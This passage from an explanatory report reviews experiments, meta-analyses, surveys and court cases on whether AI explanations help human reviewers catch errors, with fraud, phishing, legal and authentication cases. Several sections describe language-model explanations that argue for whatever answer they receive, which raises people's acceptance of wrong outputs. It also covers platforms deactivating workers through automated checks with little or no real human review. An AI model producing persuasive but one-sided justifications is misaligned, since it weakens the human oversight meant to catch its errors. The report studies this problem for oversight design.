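Only three analysts took part, although they were the shop's whole team. They also saw the displays in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the comparison. In interviews afterwards, they asked for explanations they could easily check against other parts of the payment data, which is close to what Fok and Weld recommend.

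### Eight versions of the Shapley value

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, April 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 37 participants and 3,735 case reviews. It tested whether the program's choice of substitute for an "absent" feature matters to reviewers. That choice changed the attributions for Dana's agent. The researchers compared eight substitutes with a display that had no explanation.

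The cases came from five datasets, which covered real card payments, maternal health, income and two kinds of lending. Participants saw a risk score, its rank among other cases, a bar chart of the four most influential features and short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". They could also look up the case's data. They then answered "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing. Everyone saw several versions in the same layout and in random order, without knowing which version they were seeing.

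The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The baseline is no explanation for accuracy and confidence, and the average explanation for clarity.

| Version | Substitute for an absent feature | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
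| Mean baseline | The average value | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform | Any value in the range, all equally likely | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal | Values taken together from real cases | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | Real values drawn separately for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | Values from cases similar to this one | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | Values from an altered case that gets a different result | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
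| Filtered conditional | Values from cases whose scores fall in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version reliably improved accuracy. Four of the estimates are above 1 and four are below, as one would expect if explanations made little difference. Confidence rose clearly with the mean, conditional and counterfactual versions. If 30% of ratings were "strong" without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that to about 40%.

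However, the accuracy estimates are imprecise. The published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.81 to 1.74 for the odds ratio of the joint-marginal version. If reviewers were right 75% of the time without an explanation, they could be right anywhere from 71% to 84% of the time with one. For the conditional version, the range would be 67% to 81%. The experiment therefore makes a very large benefit unlikely, but it can't rule out a benefit large enough to be useful to a fraud team, or a harm of similar size.

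Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe higher confidence with unchanged accuracy as a severe risk of automation bias. This goes slightly beyond their results, because they don't report how often people accepted a wrong score with and without an explanation. The second experiment with the three analysts is a reason for caution, because explanations raised the analysts' confidence without changing how many cases they passed to a senior colleague.

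The two versions of the explanations that raised confidence most were also the most likely to put the wrong feature first. Exact Shapley values take too long to calculate for a live service, so the researchers trained neural networks to predict them, then checked how often each network chose the same top feature as a slower reference calculation. Agreement was about 90% for the zero and filtered conditional versions but only 63% for the conditional and 53% for the counterfactual.

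Standard quality scores did not predict which explanations people found clear. The zero baseline did best on the deletion test, which developers also use for face heatmaps, but people found it the most confusing. The filtered conditional version did best on the insertion test and concentrated its explanation on the fewest features, but people rated it confusing too. Explanations focused on fewer features were associated with lower confidence. A deletion score may still help developers check faithfulness, but they can't use it to choose the display that reviewers will understand best.

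Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and on every dataset most participants said they did not know the subject. The professionals worked faster but were not detectably more accurate. Five of the seven authors work for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company whose staff also took part in both earlier experiments. The company has little obvious interest in reporting that explanations don't help, so this result is easier to accept than a favourable one would be. Still, much of the evidence on fraud analysts comes from one group of researchers.

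### Security analysts and planted mistakes

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) measured how often people overturn a system's wrong verdicts, which the fraud experiments did not. In the study, 167 professional security analysts sorted emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without help, while another saw an AI agent's verdict on each email, a short rationale and the agent's approximate accuracy.

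The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some. For a malicious email, he changed the verdict to "not malicious" and attached a plausible justification, such as one written for a genuine message from the same service. Each analyst's queue contained 20 emails marked "not malicious", one of them wrongly.

Analysts who saw the agent's output missed 46% of these planted errors, compared with 17% of the same kind of email for analysts without help. Those with help also wrongly flagged fewer harmless emails (14% against 35%), so the verdicts and rationales together worked like the persuasive explanation described earlier. With *h* at 54% and *f* at 14%, the ratio *h*/*f* was 3.9. It needed to exceed 19 to reduce errors, or 4.75 under the study's scoring, which gave four points for a malicious email and one for a harmless one.

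Bono concludes that analysts should not review emails the agent has judged harmless. This follows if the agent is right about 95% of them and a missed attack is only four times as bad as a false alarm. That would be risky for a company where one missed email could expose the payroll system.

No group saw verdicts without rationales, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the verdict. The order of the queue also differed between the groups. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, although this finding doesn't favor the product.

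### Passages compared with written explanations

In an experiment published in March 2026, Irons, Cooper and colleagues compared different kinds of support for the same AI answers. They gave 162 members of the public 15 answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals. The answers covered facts such as a study's location and main finding, and about 30% were wrong. Participants marked each answer as correct or incorrect.

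One group could open the full article, but the other two could not. The second group saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant to the answer. The third saw an explanation by a language model that the researchers had prompted to justify the answer.

The next table gives the published acceptance rates, accuracy and times. The shares of wrong answers caught and right answers rejected are estimates, calculated from acceptance and accuracy assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

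| Support | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Accuracy | Seconds per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 74% | 9% | 85.7% | 45.8 |
| Three passages | 64.7% | 81% | 16% | 83.1% | 33.0 |
| Written explanation | 86.5% | 41% | 2% | 80.8% | 25.4 |

The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they made very different errors. People with written explanations caught about half as many wrong answers as people with passages, but they also rejected very few right ones. They had more trust in the system that produced the answers, but they did not rate the explanations as more trustworthy than the other groups rated the passages or articles.

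The effect was strongest for answers that combined several facts. This is a problem for authentication, where a reviewer often has to combine information about a device, a place and a history. However, people who saw passages rejected more correct answers, perhaps when the three paragraphs did not contain enough information to confirm an answer.

The test put written explanations at a disadvantage. The model usually generated arguments for whatever answer it received, but participants were told that "a different AI" would check the answer, so they may have relied on the model as an independent second opinion. An explanation that gave the case for and against an answer might have done better.

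### An assistant that cites the court file

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, July 2026) reports a clear benefit from AI help. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who did not respond to a lawsuit. In Los Angeles, court staff have about four minutes to check whether a debt collector's file of roughly 55 pages meets more than a dozen legal requirements.

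The researchers built an assistant that first extracts relevant quotations and tables from the file. A program then checks that each one appears there and discards any it can't find. After this check, a language model writes a recommendation, such as "satisfied", with a short explanation. The reviewer can click on a citation to see the passage highlighted on the original page.

After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with or without the assistant, with a limit of ten minutes per case. The researchers compared the students' answers with labels that a majority of law student research assistants had agreed on. The assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and reduced the time per requirement by 25.9%.

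Across the seven requirements, accuracy averaged about 88% for students alone, 93% for the assistant alone and 94% for the two together. Students and assistant together did better than the assistant alone on six of the seven. This is the pattern Fok and Weld look for, but the difference was small and not statistically significant.

Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Students with the assistant correctly passed 82% of the files without errors that the collector could correct, compared with 69% for students without it. They caught 89% of the files with such errors, compared with 86%. For the most serious defects, students with the assistant caught nine of 11 and students without it caught eight of 11. Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes but still accepted some that unaided students avoided.

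This assistant plausibly did better than the written explanations about endangered animals because its evidence could be checked. A student who reads that the last payment was on 4 December 2022 can open the cited page and see the date, which is much easier than searching 55 pages. The largest gains came on requirements that involved finding particular facts in a long file. Accuracy barely improved on a requirement to compare the amounts claimed in two documents, where there was less to search for.

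The two experiments don't prove this because they differ in too many other ways. The law students had training and access to the whole file, and their assistant was right about 93% of the time, compared with 70% in the other experiment. Their experiment compared having an assistant with having none, and no group received the same recommendations without citations. The website also marked unfinished requirements as satisfied when time ran out, which could have affected the slower, unaided group more.

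Experiments that varied sources and explanations separately provide more direct support. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review them in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. They report that citing sources was associated with less reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. They suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete.

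For a login reviewer, the equivalent of the cited page would be a link from "unfamiliar device" to the company's record of laptops issued to Dana. Payment and login attributions usually lack such links.

### Making reviewers think before they accept

An explanation that is easy to check is useless if nobody checks it. Some designers therefore add a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can accept an AI system's output. For example, a reviewer might have to record a decision before seeing the system's. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues in which such steps reduced overreliance more than explanations did, though people tended to dislike the steps that worked best.

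Ghosh and colleagues tested two kinds of question with 214 people reviewing an AI system's plan for a piece of writing: what assumptions lay behind the plan, and how the result would change if a key step were different. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the task feel harder. Asking both was no better and may have been worse. In separate interviews with 12 people, participants found the less effective question more helpful, so a company should not choose between such questions by asking its reviewers which they prefer.

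Writing is very different from authentication, but agents also produce plans. If Dana's agent had shown her the step "look up A. Silva's employee number", a question about assumptions might have led her to notice that the company has two people with that name.

Another approach is to show arguments for several answers instead of recommending one. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 450 people who reported illegal posts on a simulated social network and chose the law each post broke. One group saw a single suggested law with a reason. Another saw arguments for and against several laws, with none selected in advance. A third worked without AI help.

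| AI output | Correct with one suggestion | Correct with arguments for several laws |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Right | 86.7% | 82.0% |

People who saw several options did far better when the system was wrong, even though the researchers had given the wrong law the strongest arguments. They did slightly worse when the system was right, though that difference could be due to chance. They also took longer, with a median time of 236 seconds compared with 204, and their written reasons were no better than those of the other groups.

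If both differences in the table are real, showing several options gives more correct answers only when the system errs in more than about 14% of cases. Most authentication checks err less often than that. But if a mistake in the first row did ten times as much harm as one in the second, the break-even error rate would fall below 2%.

Evidence is mixed on whether it helps reviewers to judge a case before seeing the system's answer. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 teaching experts scored videos on their own before seeing an AI system's scores, some of which the researchers had altered. The experts' agreement ratings distinguished altered scores from unaltered ones with an AUC of 0.77, meaning that an altered score would receive a lower agreement rating than an unaltered one about 77% of the time.

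The experts' own scores also moved closer to the reference scores after they saw the AI's scores. However, the person who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments, which could have exaggerated the improvement. All the experts judged before seeing the AI's scores, so there was no comparison group to test whether judging first helped. In Hua and colleagues' face-matching experiment, people also answered before they saw the system's label, yet they overturned only about a quarter of its errors.

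Forcing steps can also fail in serious professional settings. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three such steps did not reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. The steps failed particularly among people who enjoy effortful thinking less, who may be the people a company most hopes to influence.

General warnings that an AI system can make mistakes are easier to provide, but Blanchard and colleagues found weak and mixed evidence that they change behaviour. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail were more promising. For example, if a model often misses impostors in a user's first week, as the simulated AWS system did, its risk scores could include a note about this. Reviewers would then know which low scores to check again.

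The main drawback of these steps is the added time. One group reporting illegal posts took 32 seconds longer per case than the other, which would add almost nine hours over 1,000 cases. A company could limit these steps to cases near the threshold or to users with little history, where the system is more likely to be wrong.

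## Meta-analyses of explained AI advice

Most experiments with reviewers are too small to detect a modest effect, and their results often conflict. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. To put different tasks on one scale, it divides the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. By convention, a result of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

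The usual version of this measure is Hedges' *g*, which corrects for small samples. If the standard deviation of people's accuracy is 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.2 is a gain of 2 points.

### How the comparison changes the answer

Comparing explained advice with no advice measures the combined effect of the advice and the explanation. To isolate the explanation's effect, researchers have to compare explained advice with the same advice unexplained. A company deciding whether it needs reviewers has to compare reviewers who use the system with the system alone.

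Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI system on different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On hotel reviews, the AI's help raised people's scores by 14 points, but the AI alone would have scored 4 points higher than the two together. On birds, people and the AI together scored higher than either did alone.

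Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Their main baseline was whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Against it, people working with AI did worse on average, with a *g* of −0.23 and a 95% confidence interval of −0.39 to −0.07. The same experiments look much better against other baselines:

| People with AI, compared with | All effects | AI better alone (249 effects) | People better alone (121 effects) |
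|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| AI alone | 0.30 | −0.53 | 2.20 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.54 | 0.46 |

(Some entries that should be identical differ slightly because they come from separate statistical models.)

A vendor could truthfully quote the 0.64, but it may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the human alone or the AI alone.

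The middle column applies to most automatic authentication checks. In the face-matching experiments with accurate systems, the systems were far better than the volunteers, whose review added errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at judging when to trust it. The system's accuracy may also contribute, because the more accurate a system is, the more often a person who disagrees with it is wrong.

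A system that is better overall can still be worse on particular cases. For example, a risk model may outperform reviewers across all logins but do worse on the few where the reviewers can look up Dana's travel plans. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned parts of the work in advance to people or to the AI. In one, a model predicted which images it would classify better than a person, classified those, and left the rest to people. The combination was right 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. The average gain across the three experiments was 0.22, but it was not statistically significant.

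### What the explanation adds

Vaccaro and colleagues also compared experiments with and without explanations. The average effect size for humans working with AI, relative to the better of the human or the AI alone, was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without, and the difference was not significant. This evidence is indirect because the two groups of experiments may also have differed in their tasks, participants or AI systems.

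A fairer test compares groups within the same experiment. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, made this comparison using the nine suitable articles they found. Explained advice beat no advice by 0.59 standard deviations but beat unexplained advice by only 0.07, which was not significant. They estimated that the true effect of adding explanations in a new study could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, that range would run from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 7, so the average is a poor guide to the effect at any particular company.

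In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) of the University of Bamberg also meta-analyzed 27 articles. The comparison of explained AI advice with no advice covered 4,589 participants, and the comparison with unexplained advice covered 7,706.

| Explained advice, compared with | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
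| The same kind of advice, unexplained | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

On the same 10-point scale, explained advice adds about 5 points, and the explanation accounts for less than one of them. A single experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09, so null results from experiments with a few hundred people don't rule out a small benefit.

Even the 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the risk that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. Common problems were a failure to describe how researchers had assigned people to groups and the exclusion of participants after the assignment. In the comparison with unexplained advice, studies with more of these problems reported larger benefits:

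| Risk of bias | Effect of adding an explanation |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

Without the studies at high risk of bias, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. Only four of Haag's 33 studies were in that group, so the size of the trend is uncertain. The trend did not appear in the comparison with no advice, where the low-risk studies found the larger benefit (0.62 against 0.37), though that difference could be due to chance. The evidence that AI advice helps people is therefore much firmer than the evidence that explaining the advice helps.

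The result also seems fairly consistent across studies. Removing five unusual estimates left the average almost unchanged, at 0.10, and eliminated most of the variation between studies that chance would not explain. The small average is therefore less likely to be the result of many large benefits and many large harms cancelling out.

The kind of explanation made no significant difference. The estimated effects were 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for examples of similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The interval for counterfactuals, −0.26 to 0.21, is too wide to rule out a useful effect for a login reviewer. Haag did not examine explanations written by language models as a separate kind. A newer experiment on these, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), found no meaningful gain in accuracy, and reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much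 as reliance on right ones.

### Whether feedback makes explanations useful

In most of these experiments, nobody told participants whether their answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) that this makes explanations look worse than they are. A person who learns the correct answer after each case can work out which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. In a reanalysis first released in December 2025, they found that the typical study in the 74 papers analysed by Vaccaro and colleagues had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback.

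People who had both explanations and feedback outperformed the better of the two by 0.30 on average, while those who had explanations without feedback fell short of it by 0.31. Feedback made little difference without explanations. This pattern would be expected if people need experience to learn how to use an explanation, which would be important for training reviewers.

The evidence is weak, however. The interval for explanations with feedback runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or negative. The estimate comes from 24 effects in only four papers, against 148 for explanations without feedback. None of the 74 papers varied feedback experimentally, so the four may have had better results for other reasons, such as easier tasks. Berger and colleagues adjusted for a dozen other characteristics, one at a time, and the direction of the results held, but four papers are too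 few to separate the many possible causes. They say that only experiments that vary feedback can settle the question.

One of the four papers offers a more direct check, since Alufaisan and colleagues gave feedback to people both with and without explanations. The tasks included predicting whether defendants would reoffend. According to Haag, the AI's predictions improved people's accuracy, but explanations did not add significantly to it, even when combined with feedback.

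Berger and colleagues examined three datasets that recorded every answer. They found that when informative signals were available, participants learned to agree with an AI that outperformed them. This raises accuracy, but a reviewer who learns to accept nearly everything won't stop an impostor.

Reviewers of authentication decisions also get lopsided feedback, because people complain about false rejections but usually not about false acceptances. A reviewer who hears only about false rejections might reasonably become more lenient. To correct this, a company could mix in test cases with known answers, including false acceptances, and tell reviewers the result after each one.

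### The review of saliency maps

Müller's review of saliency maps covers studies found up to February 2024 and counts outcomes instead of averaging them. Of the 68 studies, 47 compared maps with no maps. Among those, 26 found benefits, 33 found null effects and 14 found harm. The counts overlap because one study could find a benefit in one condition and harm in another. All three outcomes were common, but the counts don't measure how large the benefits or harms were.

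The results again depended on the baseline. Two studies reported that maps helped people with simple image classification, but both compared performance with chance. One also replaced the names of the possible answers with labels such as "class 1", so participants had little information besides the maps. Müller found that people with maps usually did no better than the AI alone. They did do better in a few studies, but the maps may not have been the cause, because participants in some of those studies improved just as much with no maps or with deliberately uninformative ones.

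Some of the findings bear on face matching. In one series of experiments, maps helped less as the features that distinguished two classes became more alike, so they may not help much in telling Dana from her sister. In a medical study, maps helped doctors when a disease was present but led them to diagnose it in healthy patients. A map of matching regions might similarly encourage a reviewer to see a resemblance that isn't there, although no experiment has tested this.

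Müller found more consistent benefits when heatmaps were used for teaching. People who saw them while learning to distinguish similar categories were more accurate in a later test. A company might therefore benefit more from using heatmaps to train reviewers on lookalikes than from showing them during live decisions. The heatmaps would have to mark the features that actually distinguish two similar-looking people, and a model that confuses them may not be able to identify those features.

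### Rare errors and deliberate impostors

The AI is wrong less often in authentication than in most of the pooled tasks. People working alone beat the AI in about a third of the effects that Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed, so many of the systems must have made frequent mistakes. This difference matters because the meta-analyses mostly measure overall accuracy, which rare errors barely affect.

Suppose an explanation raises the share of wrong decisions that reviewers overturn from 40% to 60% and changes nothing else. If the system is wrong in 30% of cases, accuracy rises by 6 points. With a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a *g* of 0.6, a clear success by the standards of any of these meta-analyses. If the system is wrong in 1% of cases, the same improvement raises accuracy by only 0.2 points, and *g* is 0.02. A small average effect on accuracy is therefore compatible with a valuable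 effect on rare errors. It is also compatible with a harmful one, since a persuasive explanation can raise accuracy while reviewers miss more impostors. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly point out that in medical diagnosis and bail decisions, it may be worth keeping people involved if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even if the AI is more accurate on average.

The participants are also unlike most reviewers. At least 62% of the studies in Müller's review used laypeople, and only about 9% used experts in the subject. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and other participants, which makes the shortage of experts a less serious problem. But all the effects they analyzed came from laboratory or online settings, and none of the experiments can show how people behave after months in a job. Haag also excluded experiments in which the same person tried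 several displays, because practice with one can affect the next. The studies of professional fraud analysts used that design, so Haag's average omits some of the evidence closest to authentication.

Finally, few of the tasks involved an opponent trying to fool the model. In Haag's studies, people judged whether borrowers would repay loans, whether mushrooms were edible and which species a wild bee belonged to. But a thief who has Dana's laptop can log in during her normal hours to make the explanation look reassuring. Explanations that help people catch a model's accidental mistakes may be much less useful against mistakes that someone has deliberately caused.

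## Surveys of security analysts and disputed identity checks

Unlike most of the pooled experiments, interviews involve people who review security alerts for a living. Court records describe what happened after real account checks went wrong. Neither source can provide values for *h* or *f*, but both show problems that a laboratory task omits, such as a support agent who can't open the file or a missing photograph.

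### What security analysts say they want

Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks, and interviewed 24 such analysts. Their work includes dealing with suspicious logins. In one of the paper's examples, a user's remote login fails twice, then succeeds from an outside address, and a large data transfer follows.

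The survey took 15 to 20 minutes and included screenshots of two dashboards with attributions, confidence scores and attack timelines. The interviews lasted 30 to 70 minutes. Nine of the interviewees sorted incoming alerts, eleven investigated incidents and four were senior threat hunters. Rastogi and colleagues found participants through professional forums and by asking people to forward the invitation, and they acknowledge that this favours well-connected people. The paper gives no percentages from the survey, and nearly all its findings rest on the interviews, so readers can infer little from the figure of 248 about how common any opinion is.

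When an alert first came in, analysts wanted to know what had triggered it and what to do next. They rarely mentioned using detailed charts of feature contributions at that stage. One said that "diving into deep algorithm explanations slows me down". A manager wanted to know how the system had arrived at a percentage, for instance which logs or past incidents it had used to assign 92% confidence to a phishing alert.

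Analysts had more confidence in explanations that used their own organisation's records, such as a note that a user had never opened a particular file at that hour. They also wanted the system to connect related alerts, because one suspicious login may be one step in a longer attack. Senior staff asked for a record of which model had produced an explanation and when.

For Dana's risky login, these analysts would probably prefer the note about her newly issued laptop to the attribution for an unfamiliar device. This preference agrees with Fok and Weld's theory and with what the three fraud analysts asked for. Rastogi and colleagues summarise earlier research with similar results, including a study by Mink and colleagues that found machine-learning security tools often lacked context and actionable explanations. The evidence about what analysts want is therefore fairly strong.

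Analysts' preferences matter because an explanation can help only if someone reads it. But interviews can't establish whether analysts catch more errors, since an analyst who wrongly dismissed an alert usually doesn't know it. Preferences can also be a poor guide to what works. Fraud analysts felt surer with some explanations without becoming more accurate, and people reviewing AI plans preferred the less effective of two questions.

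Rastogi and colleagues also propose a "Trust–Explainability curve", on which trust rises with a moderate amount of detail and falls when there is too much. They built it by assigning trust scores to interview statements and sorting the statements by the complexity of the explanation. The paper prints 20 of these scores, from ten analysts. They average 4.8 out of 10 for low complexity, 6.5 for medium and 8.3 for high, so the printed scores show no fall. The full data may show one, and several interviewees complained of too much detail. But the downward half of the curve remains a hypothesis, and even a well-supported curve would describe only trust.

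The paper briefly describes a pilot in which analysts sorted ten alerts with either basic explanations or a display adapted to their role. The adapted display cut the average time per alert from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes. Analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, up from 64%. This match is a poor measure of error detection, because an analyst who fully trusts a confident but wrong alert counts as a success.

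### Accepting a less accurate system

According to the paper's abstract, participants consistently accepted explained outputs "even in cases of lower predictive accuracy", provided that the explanation seemed relevant and offered evidence. The published support for this is thin. It is mainly one analyst's remark that extra information that was 60% accurate would still save time in almost 60% of cases, and that analysts would learn to recognize the other cases as they used the tool.

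That attitude can be sensible. Suppose it takes four minutes to investigate an alert from scratch and one minute to check the evidence in an explanation. Checking 100 explanations takes 100 minutes. If 40 are wrong, investigating those cases takes another 160 minutes, for a total of 260 instead of 400. This saves 35% of the time, which is less than the analyst expected but still worthwhile, provided the quick check reveals which explanations are wrong.

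The same willingness could also be overreliance. In this example, an analyst who accepts every explanation that seems relevant finishes sooner and makes 40 mistakes. Experience with the tool might not reveal these mistakes, because reviewers seldom hear about false acceptances. The interviews are not enough to distinguish the two readings, because nobody gave the analysts wrong outputs and counted how many they accepted.

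### A courier locked out of his account

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Oxfordshire, began delivering food for Uber Eats in November 2019. He sometimes had to submit a selfie through the app to confirm that he owned the account. On 30 April 2021, Uber blocked his access to the app. He blamed racially biased face-recognition software and asked for a person to look at his photographs.

The Employment Tribunals' *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2022) sets out the reasons he received, along with the different account Uber gave once he had sued:

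| Date | Uber's stated reason |
|---|---|
| 30 April 2021, 9:13 pm | He had shared his account on several occasions |
| 30 April 2021, 11:56 pm | He had failed the face check |
| 1 May 2021, 8:58 am | His photographs continued to mismatch |
| November 2021, in its defence | He had failed one check by human reviewers in December 2020, and four unusual login attempts followed in April |

Couriers could choose whether software or people checked a selfie. In a human check, the selfie failed if at least two of three specialists judged that it didn't match the profile photograph. Uber said that Manjang had completed 43 checks in under eight months. He had passed all 36 for which he chose software and failed one of the seven for which he chose people.

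That failure went on his record. On 28 and 29 April 2021, Uber's systems flagged four login attempts whose times and locations suggested that more than one person might be using the account. Uber said this triggered the deactivation.

No tribunal tested this version of events at a full hearing, and Manjang disputed the records behind it. He argued that they left out selfies the app had rejected and made him retake. Uber's witness replied that those pictures were unclear and had no effect on his account. The judge in the Employment Tribunals' *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2023) confirmed an earlier refusal to throw the case out.

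The parties settled in March 2024 with no admission of liability, according to *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights*, a presentation by the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which helped pay for the case. BCLP's *UK HR Two Minute Monthly April 2024* (2024) points out that the settlement left open whether the software was racially biased.

If Uber's account is right, the face-matching model accepted every selfie it checked and the one failure came from a human check, so a heatmap of the model would not have explained the failure. One failure in 43 checks is too little evidence to show that the software was more reliable than the reviewers. Even if both were equally reliable, there would be a 16% chance (7/43) of the failure falling among the seven human checks.

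Stating the facts plainly and accurately would probably have helped much more. Uber could have told Manjang that reviewers had rejected his selfie of 1 December, shown him the picture, and listed the times and places of the four logins. He could then have identified himself in the photograph and said where he had been. Instead, he had to answer an accusation of sharing his account and a report of a failed face check, without knowing what to dispute.

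Uber said that his complaint had gone by mistake to a support team that had no access to the face-check records and sent him standard replies. One agent told him that Uber had reviewed his account, but Uber later could not establish what review, if any, had taken place.

When staff examined Manjang's case, the December selfie was unavailable for privacy reasons. They could not confirm the failure without it, so they restored his access in September 2021. Uber later recovered the picture and found that it was dark but probably showed him. The photograph revealed the likely error, which is a practical reason to keep the evidence behind a decision as well as an audit record of it. Nobody told Manjang at the time that he could work again, and the EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* reports that he never got a full explanation of the process that restored his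 access.

Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* reports similar complaints from some American delivery workers, who blamed their deactivation on face recognition that failed after they changed their appearance. Such cases show that a failure can happen, and sometimes how, but not how often. Courts hear only the disputes of people who complain and can pay for a lawyer or find someone else to pay.

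### Who reviewed the Amsterdam drivers

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The case closest to authentication involved four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently closed. Uber accused them of fraud, not of failing an identity check, but the procedure was similar in that software raised a suspicion and people were supposed to confirm it.

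BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes the software as applying dozens of rules to detect fraud. Two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision, and company protocol required them to consider facts beyond the software's output. According to a lower court's ruling, summarised in WageIndicator's *March 2021* (2021), the two had to agree. On paper, this was a stricter review than most of the experiments tested.

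The appeal court was not persuaded that it worked that way. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023), Uber had not shown that the risk team's work was much more than symbolic. There were no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and then used the conversation to decide whether to close the account. The four drivers had received notices alleging fraud, but nobody had spoken to them. (The same summary also contains a sentence saying that the human involvement was meaningful. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) and the AI Incident Database both support the finding that it was symbolic.)

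A researcher would want figures close to those the court lacked. If a team confirms every flag, both *h* and *f* are zero, and the reviewers have no effect on the outcome, however carefully the protocol describes their work. Test cases with known answers could show whether review was merely symbolic. A low rate of overturned flags would not prove that it was, since nearly all the flags might be right.

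The court ordered Uber to give the drivers the personal data behind the decisions, in a form that let them check whether it had been used accurately and lawfully. Uber could not refuse outright on trade secret grounds. The order comes close to Fok and Weld's standard, except that the person checking the decision is the driver the company refused. A driver may know at once that a suspicious-looking trip was a detour around roadworks, which a reviewer in another country could not tell from the data.

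It is not known whether such an explanation would have exposed an error in these cases. The ruling established what the drivers were entitled to know but did not clear them of fraud. Eurofound reports that in October 2023, in a case concerning two of the drivers, a court found that Uber had still not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

The related rulings matter for risk scores more generally. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands* lists calculating "fraud probability scores" among the practices that met the legal test for automated decisions, so drivers could ask about the logic behind them.

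A later case concerned automatic blocking, the first step in this kind of process. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over decisions made between 2018 and 2022. The French regulator, CNIL, worked on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) says that Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud with a "complete absence of human intervention". The fine also covered blocks for low customer ratings. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* adds that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. Uber has since ended the practices and appealed the fine.

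A driver who is blocked automatically does not recover the income lost during the block, even if a careful reviewer later clears them. An explanation shown to that reviewer can shorten the block only if the review happens soon.

### What EU law requires companies to explain

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When the law allows such a decision, the person can usually ask for human review, give their side and contest the result. They also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

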